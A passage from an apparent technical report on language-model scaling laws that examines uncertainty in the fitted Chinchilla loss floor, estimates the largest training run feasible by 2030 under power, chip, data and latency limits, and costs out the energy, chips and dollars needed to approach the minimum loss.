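In the replicated fit, increasing compute 400-fold, from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, reduces the gap to about a third of its size. The total loss falls only 1.7%, from 1.864 to 1.833.

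The exponents in the two fits, 0.178 and 0.155, are close, but the compute depends on 1/k, which is 5.6 for the first fit and 6.5 for the second. Their compute estimates differ by a factor of about 100 for the 0.01 target and about 20,000 for the 0.00002 target.

The original values are worse for two reasons. First, Hoffmann and colleagues printed the data exponent β as 0.28, although the comments in the paper's source file give 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this rounding makes the data term about 13% too large for 10^11 tokens. (The table above uses the unrounded values.) Second, the optimizer, the program that searches for the best parameters, stopped while it could still improve the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had given it the average of the errors over all training runs instead of the sum, which made every improvement look tiny. They have confirmed this explanation.

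The early stop also made the original fit look much more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how N grows with compute. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data when they replicated the fit, so they read each loss from the colour of a dot on a chart. The colour scale has 256 steps, which limits the precision to about 0.01 nats. The main fit leaves out five of the 245 runs they recovered, all large models trained on very little text. The standard error for the floor E is 0.03 nats, which is twice the gap that the fit predicts for 2 × 10^29 FLOP and three times the largest target.

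### Predicting large runs from small ones

The largest runs used for the Chinchilla fits trained models with about 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, so none can have used much more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP (own calculation). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 4 million times larger. The calculations for the 0.001 target extend the curve by a factor of more than 20 trillion in compute.

Nobody can test the curve that far out, but developers have tested such curves over shorter distances. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from the run.

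The most detailed public test is from 2026. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, trained a family of models called Delphi with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. A single recipe determines each model's settings from its budget. The team fitted a scaling law to the small models and published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

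If the loss was around 2 nats, 0.2% is about 0.004 nats. That is excellent for planning a training run, but it is 40% of the largest target gap, four times the middle one and 200 times the smallest.

The match on the largest run may also have been somewhat lucky. *Meta Models* (2026) tests several ways of predicting training results, with Delphi as one of its cases. It compares forecasts for seven runs larger than any in the fitted data: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The Marin team's forecasts missed by 0.018 nats on average. If this is the same loss that Marin describes, the forecasts for the six runs below 10^23 FLOP missed by about 0.02 nats on average, five times as much as the one for the largest run (own calculation). A standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to all 81 smaller runs, missed by 0.149 nats. The best method was a neural network that corrects the Chinchilla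 formula's errors. Its own error grew from 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP to 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23.

These tests support the shape of the curve over three or four orders of magnitude, but they are a weak test of the floor. They all compare total loss with a prediction, and the gap is still large at these sizes. Even for Chinchilla, which is bigger than any Delphi model, the gap is about 0.157 nats on the replicated fit (own calculation). A forecast of total loss can therefore be very accurate even if the floor is wrong by several hundredths of a nat.

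### Why the floor matters most near zero

An error in the estimated floor is a fixed number of nats, so it becomes a larger fraction of the gap as the gap shrinks and can be as large as the gap itself.

For example, suppose that the true floor is 0.005 nats above the fitted value of 1.8172, and that the rest of the formula is right. We want to know how much compute it takes to get to a certain total loss:

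- To reach 1.974, Chinchilla's predicted loss, the gap has to be 0.152 instead of 0.157. This takes about 20% more compute.
- To reach 1.8272, which is 0.01 above the fitted floor, the gap has to be 0.005 instead of 0.01. This takes 49 times more compute.
- If the true floor were 0.01 higher than the fitted one, no amount of compute would be enough to reach 1.8272.

A small error e in the estimated floor generally multiplies the estimated compute by roughly exp(e / (k × gap)), so the effect grows exponentially as the gap shrinks. (This is the report's own calculation.)

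The floor affects the estimate of k, even though the targets are defined as distances from the true floor, because researchers get the gaps by subtracting the floor from the losses they measure. A lower floor increases all the measured gaps by the same amount. The small gaps increase by a larger proportion, which makes the line flatter.

To see how much this matters, take two runs that lie exactly on the replicated curve, one with 10^20 FLOP and a loss of 2.553 and the other with 10^22 FLOP and a loss of 2.141. Then move the floor up or down by one standard error, 0.03 nats, and draw a new power law through the same two points (own calculations):

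| Floor | k | Loss at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Compute for 0.01 | Compute for 0.001 | Compute for 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7872 | 0.168 | 1.923 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^37 | 2.1 × 10^47 |
| 1.8172 | 0.178 | 1.934 | 3.0 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^36 | 4.1 × 10^45 |
| 1.8472 | 0.190 | 1.946 | 5.2 × 10^29 | 9.3 × 10^34 | 7.8 × 10^43 |

All three curves fit both runs perfectly. For a run 300 times larger than the second one, their predicted losses are within about 0.023 nats of each other, or 1.2% of the loss. But the compute they predict for reaching a gap of 0.01 nats differs by a factor of 33. The factor is 170 for a gap of 0.001 nats and 2,700 for 0.00002.

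A test as good as Delphi's, over a 300-fold increase, would narrow the estimate of the floor but still leave it uncertain by about 0.01 nats, as much as the largest target gap. In this example, moving the floor by 0.03 nats changes the predicted loss of the larger run by about 0.0115 nats, so a prediction error of 0.004 nats is compatible with an error of about 0.01 nats in the floor (own calculation).

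To measure the floor better, developers would have to train models with much smaller gaps, which would take the compute we are trying to estimate. Czech and colleagues leave such small gaps out of their analysis. They assume that budgets are small enough for scaling laws to be informative, because once E makes up nearly all of the loss, how the budget is split makes little difference.

### Curves that match the data equally well

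The ambiguity remains even when a fit uses many runs instead of two, as real fits do. Mlodozeniec and Frei's compute estimates came from four real sets of runs, and they still differed by factors of 14 to 146 between equally good curves. The sets included the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Delphi's runs, so the ambiguity affects both the baseline fit and the most successful public forecast.

They fitted the standard formula in the usual way, starting an optimizer from thousands of different points and keeping the best result. They then used a local search to find the most extreme curves that fit equally well. A local search can miss more extreme curves, so the true range is at least as wide as the one they found.

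Part of the range comes from imperfect fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a slower method that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. The usual method's errors were between 2% and 180% above the minimum, depending on the data. More curves can match a loose fit than a close one, so better fitting usually narrows the range.

In an artificial example, two curves had fitting errors provably within 1% of the minimum, but their compute estimates differed by a factor of 75. This can happen because the five parameters in the standard formula can compensate for one another. A curve with a lower loss floor and a smaller exponent can fit the same points if its coefficient is adjusted to match.

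Another way to see this is to compare fits to the Chinchilla experiments. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the runs, all below 10^21 FLOP, with several methods. The methods differ in how much weight they give to outliers and in whether they compare the losses or their logarithms. The table shows the two with the highest and lowest floors next to the two published fits (own calculations from the published parameters):

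| Fit | Floor | Loss at 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Gap at 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Compute for 0.01 | Compute for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.693 | 1.725 | 0.031 | 3.1 × 10^32 | 8.9 × 10^38 |
| Replicated (2024) | 1.817 | 1.833 | 0.016 | 3.0 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^36 |
| Czech and colleagues, less weight on outliers | 1.827 | 1.842 | 0.015 | 2.0 × 10^30 | 6.9 × 10^35 |
| Czech and colleagues, least squares | 1.905 | 1.914 | 0.009 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^34 |

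On the least-squares fit, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP gets within 0.01 nats of the floor because that fit has a high floor. The run's predicted loss of 1.914 is the highest in the table and nearly 0.1 nats above the floor of the replicated fit. A model within 0.01 nats of one fit's floor can therefore be worse than a model 0.03 nats from another fit's floor.

The formula itself might also be wrong. It adds up a term for model size and a term for data, which implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power m:

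L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^m

With m = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Kaplan and colleagues introduced the idea of tying the two terms together in their 2020 formula, which had a similar outer power but no floor. Videau and colleagues tested their version on three runs of about 10^22 FLOP, larger than the runs they had fitted. Its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. For the largest models in the other set of runs, called Farseer, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

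The best split works the same way in this formula, so the compute exponent is m × αβ/(α + β). The power m came out well below 1 on both sets of runs, and the floor dropped a lot (exponents and compute factors are own calculations from the rounded parameters):

| Data | Formula | Floor | Compute exponent | Compute to cut the gap tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own 134 runs | Chinchilla | 1.75 | 0.162 | 1.5 million times |
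| Their own 134 runs | With power m | 1.14 | 0.105 | 3.5 billion times |
| Farseer, 404 runs | Chinchilla | 0.45 | 0.127 | 74 million times |
| Farseer, 404 runs | With power m | 0.03 | 0.072 | 75 trillion times |

Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero. With a power below 1, the reducible part of the loss shrinks so slowly that part of it looks like a constant over the range of the data. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the total loss can be measured from the data, but not how much of it is a floor and how much is a slowly shrinking term.

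Both changes make the targets harder to reach, because today's gaps are larger than the Chinchilla formula implies and each further cut takes more compute. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, the fitted power was much closer to 1, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one. So there is little reason to replace the baseline fit for those data, though its estimates may well be optimistic for other models and text.

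The 0.01 target takes 15 times the budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on the replicated fit, which is within the range that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. The fits in the tables put the compute needed between slightly below the budget and 1,600 times the budget, so we can't tell from the curves whether a run of that size would reach the target.

For the 0.001 target, the least-squares fit gives the lowest estimate, 1.3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is about 66,000 times the budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and the other fits give at least 460,000 times the budget (own calculations). On the same least-squares fit, the 0.00002 target takes about 5 × 10^42 FLOP, more than 20 trillion times the budget (own calculation). To reach either target within the budget, training methods would have to improve enormously, or the loss would have to start falling much faster than on any of these curves.

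## How large a training run could be built by 2030, and what limits it?

By 2030, one company could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 200 times the compute of the largest run of 2026. Electricity supply would probably be the first limit on a larger run.

The figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024 by Epoch AI, the research group behind the Direct Approach. Since then, chip production has grown about as fast as the forecast assumed. But developers put a much smaller share of their chips into any one run than it assumed, so runs may well grow more slowly than chip supply would allow.

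### Chips × speed × utilization × time

The compute of a training run is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose that a large run of 2026 uses 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months (7.9 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% utilization. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the run takes

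200,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (own calculation).

The same chips would do half as many operations with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so forecasters count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

Developers often publish none of these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates the compute from a model's benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size changes the gap by only about 15% on the replicated fit (2.2^0.178 ≈ 1.15, own calculation).

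### Four limits on a run in 2030

The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and their size had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 5 × 10^25 × 4^6 ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI examined four things that might stop the trend earlier: power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays inside a cluster of chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 GPUs. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But by 2030, chips should be about 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic uses half as much energy, and runs might last 3 times as long. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor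 of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

One company may be able to supply the 6 GW needed for a single run in 2030. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and 15% growth a year would take them to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as web services would need about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI's best guess was that the company with the most capacity would hold a third of this 30 GW and could put 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 GW. Allowing for errors in each step gives a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

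A single campus is unlikely to supply 8 GW. Campuses of 1 to 5 GW seemed possible by 2030, enough for 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so a larger run would have to link several sites. The sites would exchange updates to the model after every batch of training text. Each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, which allows up to 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With one 2024 network switch per site, the links could carry the updates for a run of up to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The faster links that Epoch AI expected by 2030 would allow 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

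A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP also needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab can get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers must produce about 100 million. The bottlenecks are the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to each processor and the packaging step that joins the two. Epoch AI estimated from manufacturers' plans that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its median projection, one lab could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Its projections range from 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

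The data estimate assumes the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP. With 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion usable tokens of text, images and video, this gives 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much images and video can substitute for text.

The last limit would remain even with unlimited power, chips and data, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Training updates the model once per batch of text, and each batch must pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Each layer requires eight matrix multiplications per batch, and a group of eight linked chips needs about 14 microseconds for each, mostly to exchange results. So every layer adds at least 110 microseconds per batch, however many chips the developer buys.

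Bigger batches spread this delay over more tokens. But training uses each batch to estimate how the model should change, and beyond a *critical batch size*, extra tokens barely improve that estimate. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size that GPT-4 reportedly reached, a model with 700 trillion parameters would train on 14 quadrillion tokens in 233 million batches. Over nine months, that leaves 0.1 seconds per batch, enough for about 850 layers (own calculations). Epoch AI calculated that this is about the largest model that could finish in time, in a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, assuming that the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters.

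In practice, a model that big has to spread each layer over many groups of chips, so each layer takes about 400 microseconds and the largest possible run shrinks to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The final range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP also assumes that larger models can use larger batches, based on a conjecture by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that the best batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. If they are right, this limit loosens a little as models get closer to the minimum loss.

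| Limit | Assumption for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Networks like today's, up to nine months | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

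Epoch AI concluded that training runs of up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 if a company were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

The latency limit matters most for the target gaps. On the replicated fit, a gap of 0.01 nats takes 3.0 × 10^30 FLOP, the bottom of the latency range. A run at the top of the range would still leave a gap of 0.005, and reaching 0.001 would take 12,000 times more compute than that run (own calculations). Without faster networks, shallower models or bigger batches, no amount of money would be enough to reach a gap of 0.001 in one nine-month run.

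### What has happened since 2024

At fourfold growth per year, the largest training run of 2026 should take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So the trend has held over two years.

Growth in training compute looks slower over a longer period. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, took about 48 times as much, or roughly threefold growth a year. From 10^27 FLOP in 2026, fourfold annual growth would reach 2.6 × 10^29 in 2030, while threefold growth would reach 8 × 10^28 (own calculations). Larger runs may also exist that nobody outside the labs knows about, since the big developers now publish very little about training.

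The labs had a reason to hold back. A huge run risks a lot of compute on one training recipe, so developers spend heavily on experiments first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which had trained on more data than any other model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because it lacked other labs' improvements in method.

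Data centres have grown faster than training runs. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, though errors in the data mean the rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was due to take the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site was likely to beat it by much until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million at the start of 2028, should then bring the record back to the trend.

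At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could do 7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, seven times the largest known run. Hyperion could do 2.3 × 10^28 in three months and 7 × 10^28 in nine. If the capacity of the largest site then kept growing 3.3-fold a year until the start of 2030, it would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents, which could do 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in three months (own calculations).

However, that site would need about 18 GW, even if chips keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year (own calculation, starting from the 1.1 GW that a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents uses today). In 2024, Epoch AI thought a site on a local grid was unlikely to get more than 10 GW. Dates for individual sites are also unreliable. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale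 runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months after this forecast, the site wasn't among the expected record holders.

Chip production has kept pace with the 2024 forecast. That forecast assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more chips each year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, so new capacity would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year (own calculation). According to Epoch AI, new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of all the AI capacity that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

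That growth can't easily continue to 2030, again because of power. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two thirds of them that year. If yearly sales kept growing 2.5-fold, the world would have about 870 million by the start of 2030, which would need some 380 GW (own calculations). Working with EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI found it plausible that AI data centres worldwide would have more than 100 GW by 2030. Either the growth in chips slows well before then, or power companies have to expand much faster than projected.

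The labs have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI capacity in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% in five years. After that, the two companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's, and quadrupling it each year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually.

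### How long runs last, and how long it takes to build for them

Longer training runs provide more compute without extra chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training time will probably stop growing at around nine months.

Each year, hardware gives about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar, and training methods get about 3 times as much out of the same compute, for a combined improvement of about fourfold a year, or 11.7% a month. A lab that wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and can't change its chips or methods once a run has started, may therefore do better by waiting to start. Each month it waits makes the rest of its training 11.7% more productive but leaves one month less to train. Waiting improves the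 final model as long as one month is less than 11.7% of the time left, which is true until 8.6 months remain (own derivation, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate).

On the current trend, runs reach this length around May 2027, but could do so as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. After that, developers would have to grow their clusters faster to keep total compute growing at the same rate. If total compute has been growing fivefold a year, and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, then more and faster chips account for a factor of only about 3.6 (own calculation).

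A lab can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands of them in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to two years to build, a very large one up to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and seeing whether it pays. Growth would slow if investors waited for those results before funding the next increase.

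If the extra year for each tenfold increase also applied to training runs, a tenfold increase would take 2.66 years instead of the 1.66 years it takes at fourfold annual growth, and growth would fall to 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the largest run of 2030 would then use about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. If each tenfold increase added only four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, that run would use 1 × 10^29 FLOP (own calculations).

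Runs might escape the delay for another year or two, because labs can put a larger share of their existing chips into them. Construction can also go faster than expected. The Colossus 1 data centre took 122 days to build, against the usual one to two years. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it had brought its forecast for the site forward to the start of 2028.

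### How many of a lab's chips go to one run?

The 2024 forecast estimated that the largest run could use about 26% of all AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. This assumes that Google, the company with the most chips, would use 80% of its chips to train a new model and the other 20% to run older models for customers.

That is far from what labs have done. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other lab except possibly Google DeepMind. Only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. A run of 10^27 FLOP over three months takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, which is 9% of what OpenAI had and 1% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide (own calculations).

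A lab could therefore make its largest run about nine times bigger without buying more chips, but only once, and it would have to stop most of its experiments and turn away customers. On a logarithmic scale, this ninefold increase would account for about 41% of the 200-fold growth from 2026 to 2030 (own calculation: ln 9 / ln 200 ≈ 0.41).

A forecast from 2026 is based on the data centres and chips that one leading lab can expect to have each year, and assumes that a three-month run uses a quarter to a third of the lab's power. The forecast run uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the same as the worked example above, 2 × 10^28 in 2028, 1 × 10^29 in 2030 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. In 2031, the lab has 40 GW and uses 11 GW for the run, enough to power about 5 million processors, each with a peak speed of 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed for three months, or 7.9 × 10^6 seconds,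 they perform 5 × 10^6 × 1.4 × 10^16 × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^29 operations.

This forecast is only about a year behind Epoch AI's, but the agreement is partly luck, because the assumptions are quite different. This forecast gives the lab much more power than Epoch AI did in 2024, but a smaller share of it goes to the run, and the run is shorter. Epoch AI's run uses 6 GW for about seven months, or 42 gigawatt-months, and the 2031 run uses 33 (own calculations). If a lab with 40 GW put 80% of its power into a seven-month run, as Epoch AI assumed, it could reach 1.5 × 10^30 (own calculation: 2.2 × 10^29 × 32/11 × 7/3).

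Epoch AI's report with EPRI supports the central figure with a projection of power demand. The largest runs already draw more than 100 MW, and Epoch AI expects their power use to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, reaching 4 to 16 GW in 2030. At the ratio of compute to power in the 2024 forecast, that would be 1.3 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP (own calculation). The report extrapolated demand and did not model in detail whether utilities could supply the upper end.

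All these budgets count the whole training run, but the Chinchilla curve covers only *pretraining*, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This doesn't bring the model closer to the minimum loss on text. If half of a 2 × 10^29 budget went to reinforcement learning, the gap to that minimum would be 0.018 nats instead of 0.016 (own calculation).

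### Policy could set a lower limit

Governments could also block or delay runs of this size. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block risky training, and that labs should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. If this wait delayed each new run by the full 90 days, the schedule would slip by about a year over four generations of models. At fourfold annual growth, that would cut the 2030 budget from 2 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP (own calculation). Blocking the largest runs would have a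 much greater effect.

### Three budgets for 2030

The gaps below are this report's calculations from the replicated fit. They assume that the whole budget goes to pretraining, with the best split between model size and amount of training text.

| Budget | FLOP | How it could come about | Gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 × 10^28 | Power at the bottom of the 2024 range, or long construction times and a small share of chips for each run | 0.024 |
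| Central | 2 × 10^29 | Fourfold growth continues, with about 6 GW for one run | 0.016 |
| High | 2 × 10^30 | Power at the top of the 2024 range, about 45 GW across linked sites | 0.011 |

The high budget is 100 times the low one, but its gap is only slightly less than half as large. Even the high budget just misses the 0.01 target. Across the budgets, the gaps differ by at most 0.014 nats, which is less than half the standard error of the fitted floor.

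## What would the missing compute cost in energy, chips, dollars and years?

Training to within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss would be very expensive but conceivable. With the efficiency and prices that forecasters expect around 2030, the run would use as much electricity as the world generates in four days and about $600 billion worth of computing. Getting within 0.001 nats would take about 4,400 years of the world's electricity and 2,200 years of its economic output. These figures are based on the replicated fit, which gives 3.0 × 10^30 FLOP for a gap of 0.01 nats, 1.2 × 10^36 for 0.001 and 4.1 × 10^45 for 0.00002. On the original fit, the electricity and money needed are at least 100 times higher in every case.

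### Energy

An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts and has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, which is about 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. A whole data centre does far fewer. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that less than half of a data centre's power reaches the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. The chips also reach only about 40% of their peak speed. Together, these give 2.9 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule (own calculation).

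A real site comes close to this. The site with 700,000 H100-equivalents uses 1.1 GW, so it does 700,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 / (1.1 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^11 useful FLOP per joule. A single training run provides another check. According to Ostrovsky, training the final version of Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If this counts all forms of energy, at roughly 300 billion joules per person, the run took 1.2 × 10^15 joules. For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule (own calculations).

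Epoch AI's work on power demand found that the energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year. If this continues, data centres will do about 2.5 × 10^12 useful FLOP per joule by around 2031, five times as much as today. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from 500 systems that the leading one in June 2030 will do 2 × 10^22 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and use 9 GW. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, that is 1.8 × 10^12 useful FLOP per joule (own calculation). So 2.5 × 10^12 is a little optimistic for 2030, and the energy estimates below are more likely too low than too high.

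The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules. For the 0.001 target, the calculation is

1.2 × 10^36 FLOP / (2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule) = 4.8 × 10^23 joules,

which is about 4,400 years of world electricity. At today's efficiency, it would be 22,000 years. The 0.01 target takes 1.2 × 10^18 joules, or four days, and the 2030 budget of 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes less than seven hours (own calculations).

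According to Ostrovsky, AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about 1% of the 3,400 GW of electricity that the world generates on average. By 2030, AI might have 100 GW. A single training run using all of that would reach the 0.01 target in about five months and the 0.001 target in about 150,000 years (own calculations).

### Chips

One H100-equivalent running for a year at 40% utilization does

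(2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Finishing the 0.01 run in a year would therefore take 120 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The 0.001 run would take 48 trillion (1.2 × 10^36 / (2.5 × 10^22)), or about 6,000 for every person alive. Making them at the 2025 rate of production would take more than 3 million years (own calculations).

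Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach about 65 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. That is half of what the 0.01 run needs, but the 0.001 run would still need about 700,000 times that capacity, compared with 2.4 million times the earlier stock (own calculations).

The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. A single run on all 6.1 million H100-equivalents would have taken 20 years to reach a gap of 0.01 (own calculation).

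### Dollars

A dollar buys about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP if data-centre equipment lasts five years (own calculation). A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That comes to $42.5 billion over five years. With today's chips, a gigawatt supports about 640,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Over five years they do 640,000 × 5 × (2.5 × 10^22) = 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

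Renting costs somewhat more, partly because the price includes the cloud companies' profit. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, a figure that Epoch AI used to check its chip estimates. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily over the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, so each one cost about $18,000 a year and OpenAI got 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per dollar (own calculation).

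Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Four more years of this would raise 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar to about 5 × 10^18 in 2030. At that price, the 0.001 target costs

1.2 × 10^36 / (5 × 10^18) = $2.4 × 10^17,

or 240 quadrillion dollars. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of what the world produces in a year, which makes world output roughly $110 trillion. The run would therefore cost about 2,200 years of it. The 0.01 target costs $600 billion, or two days of world output (own calculations).

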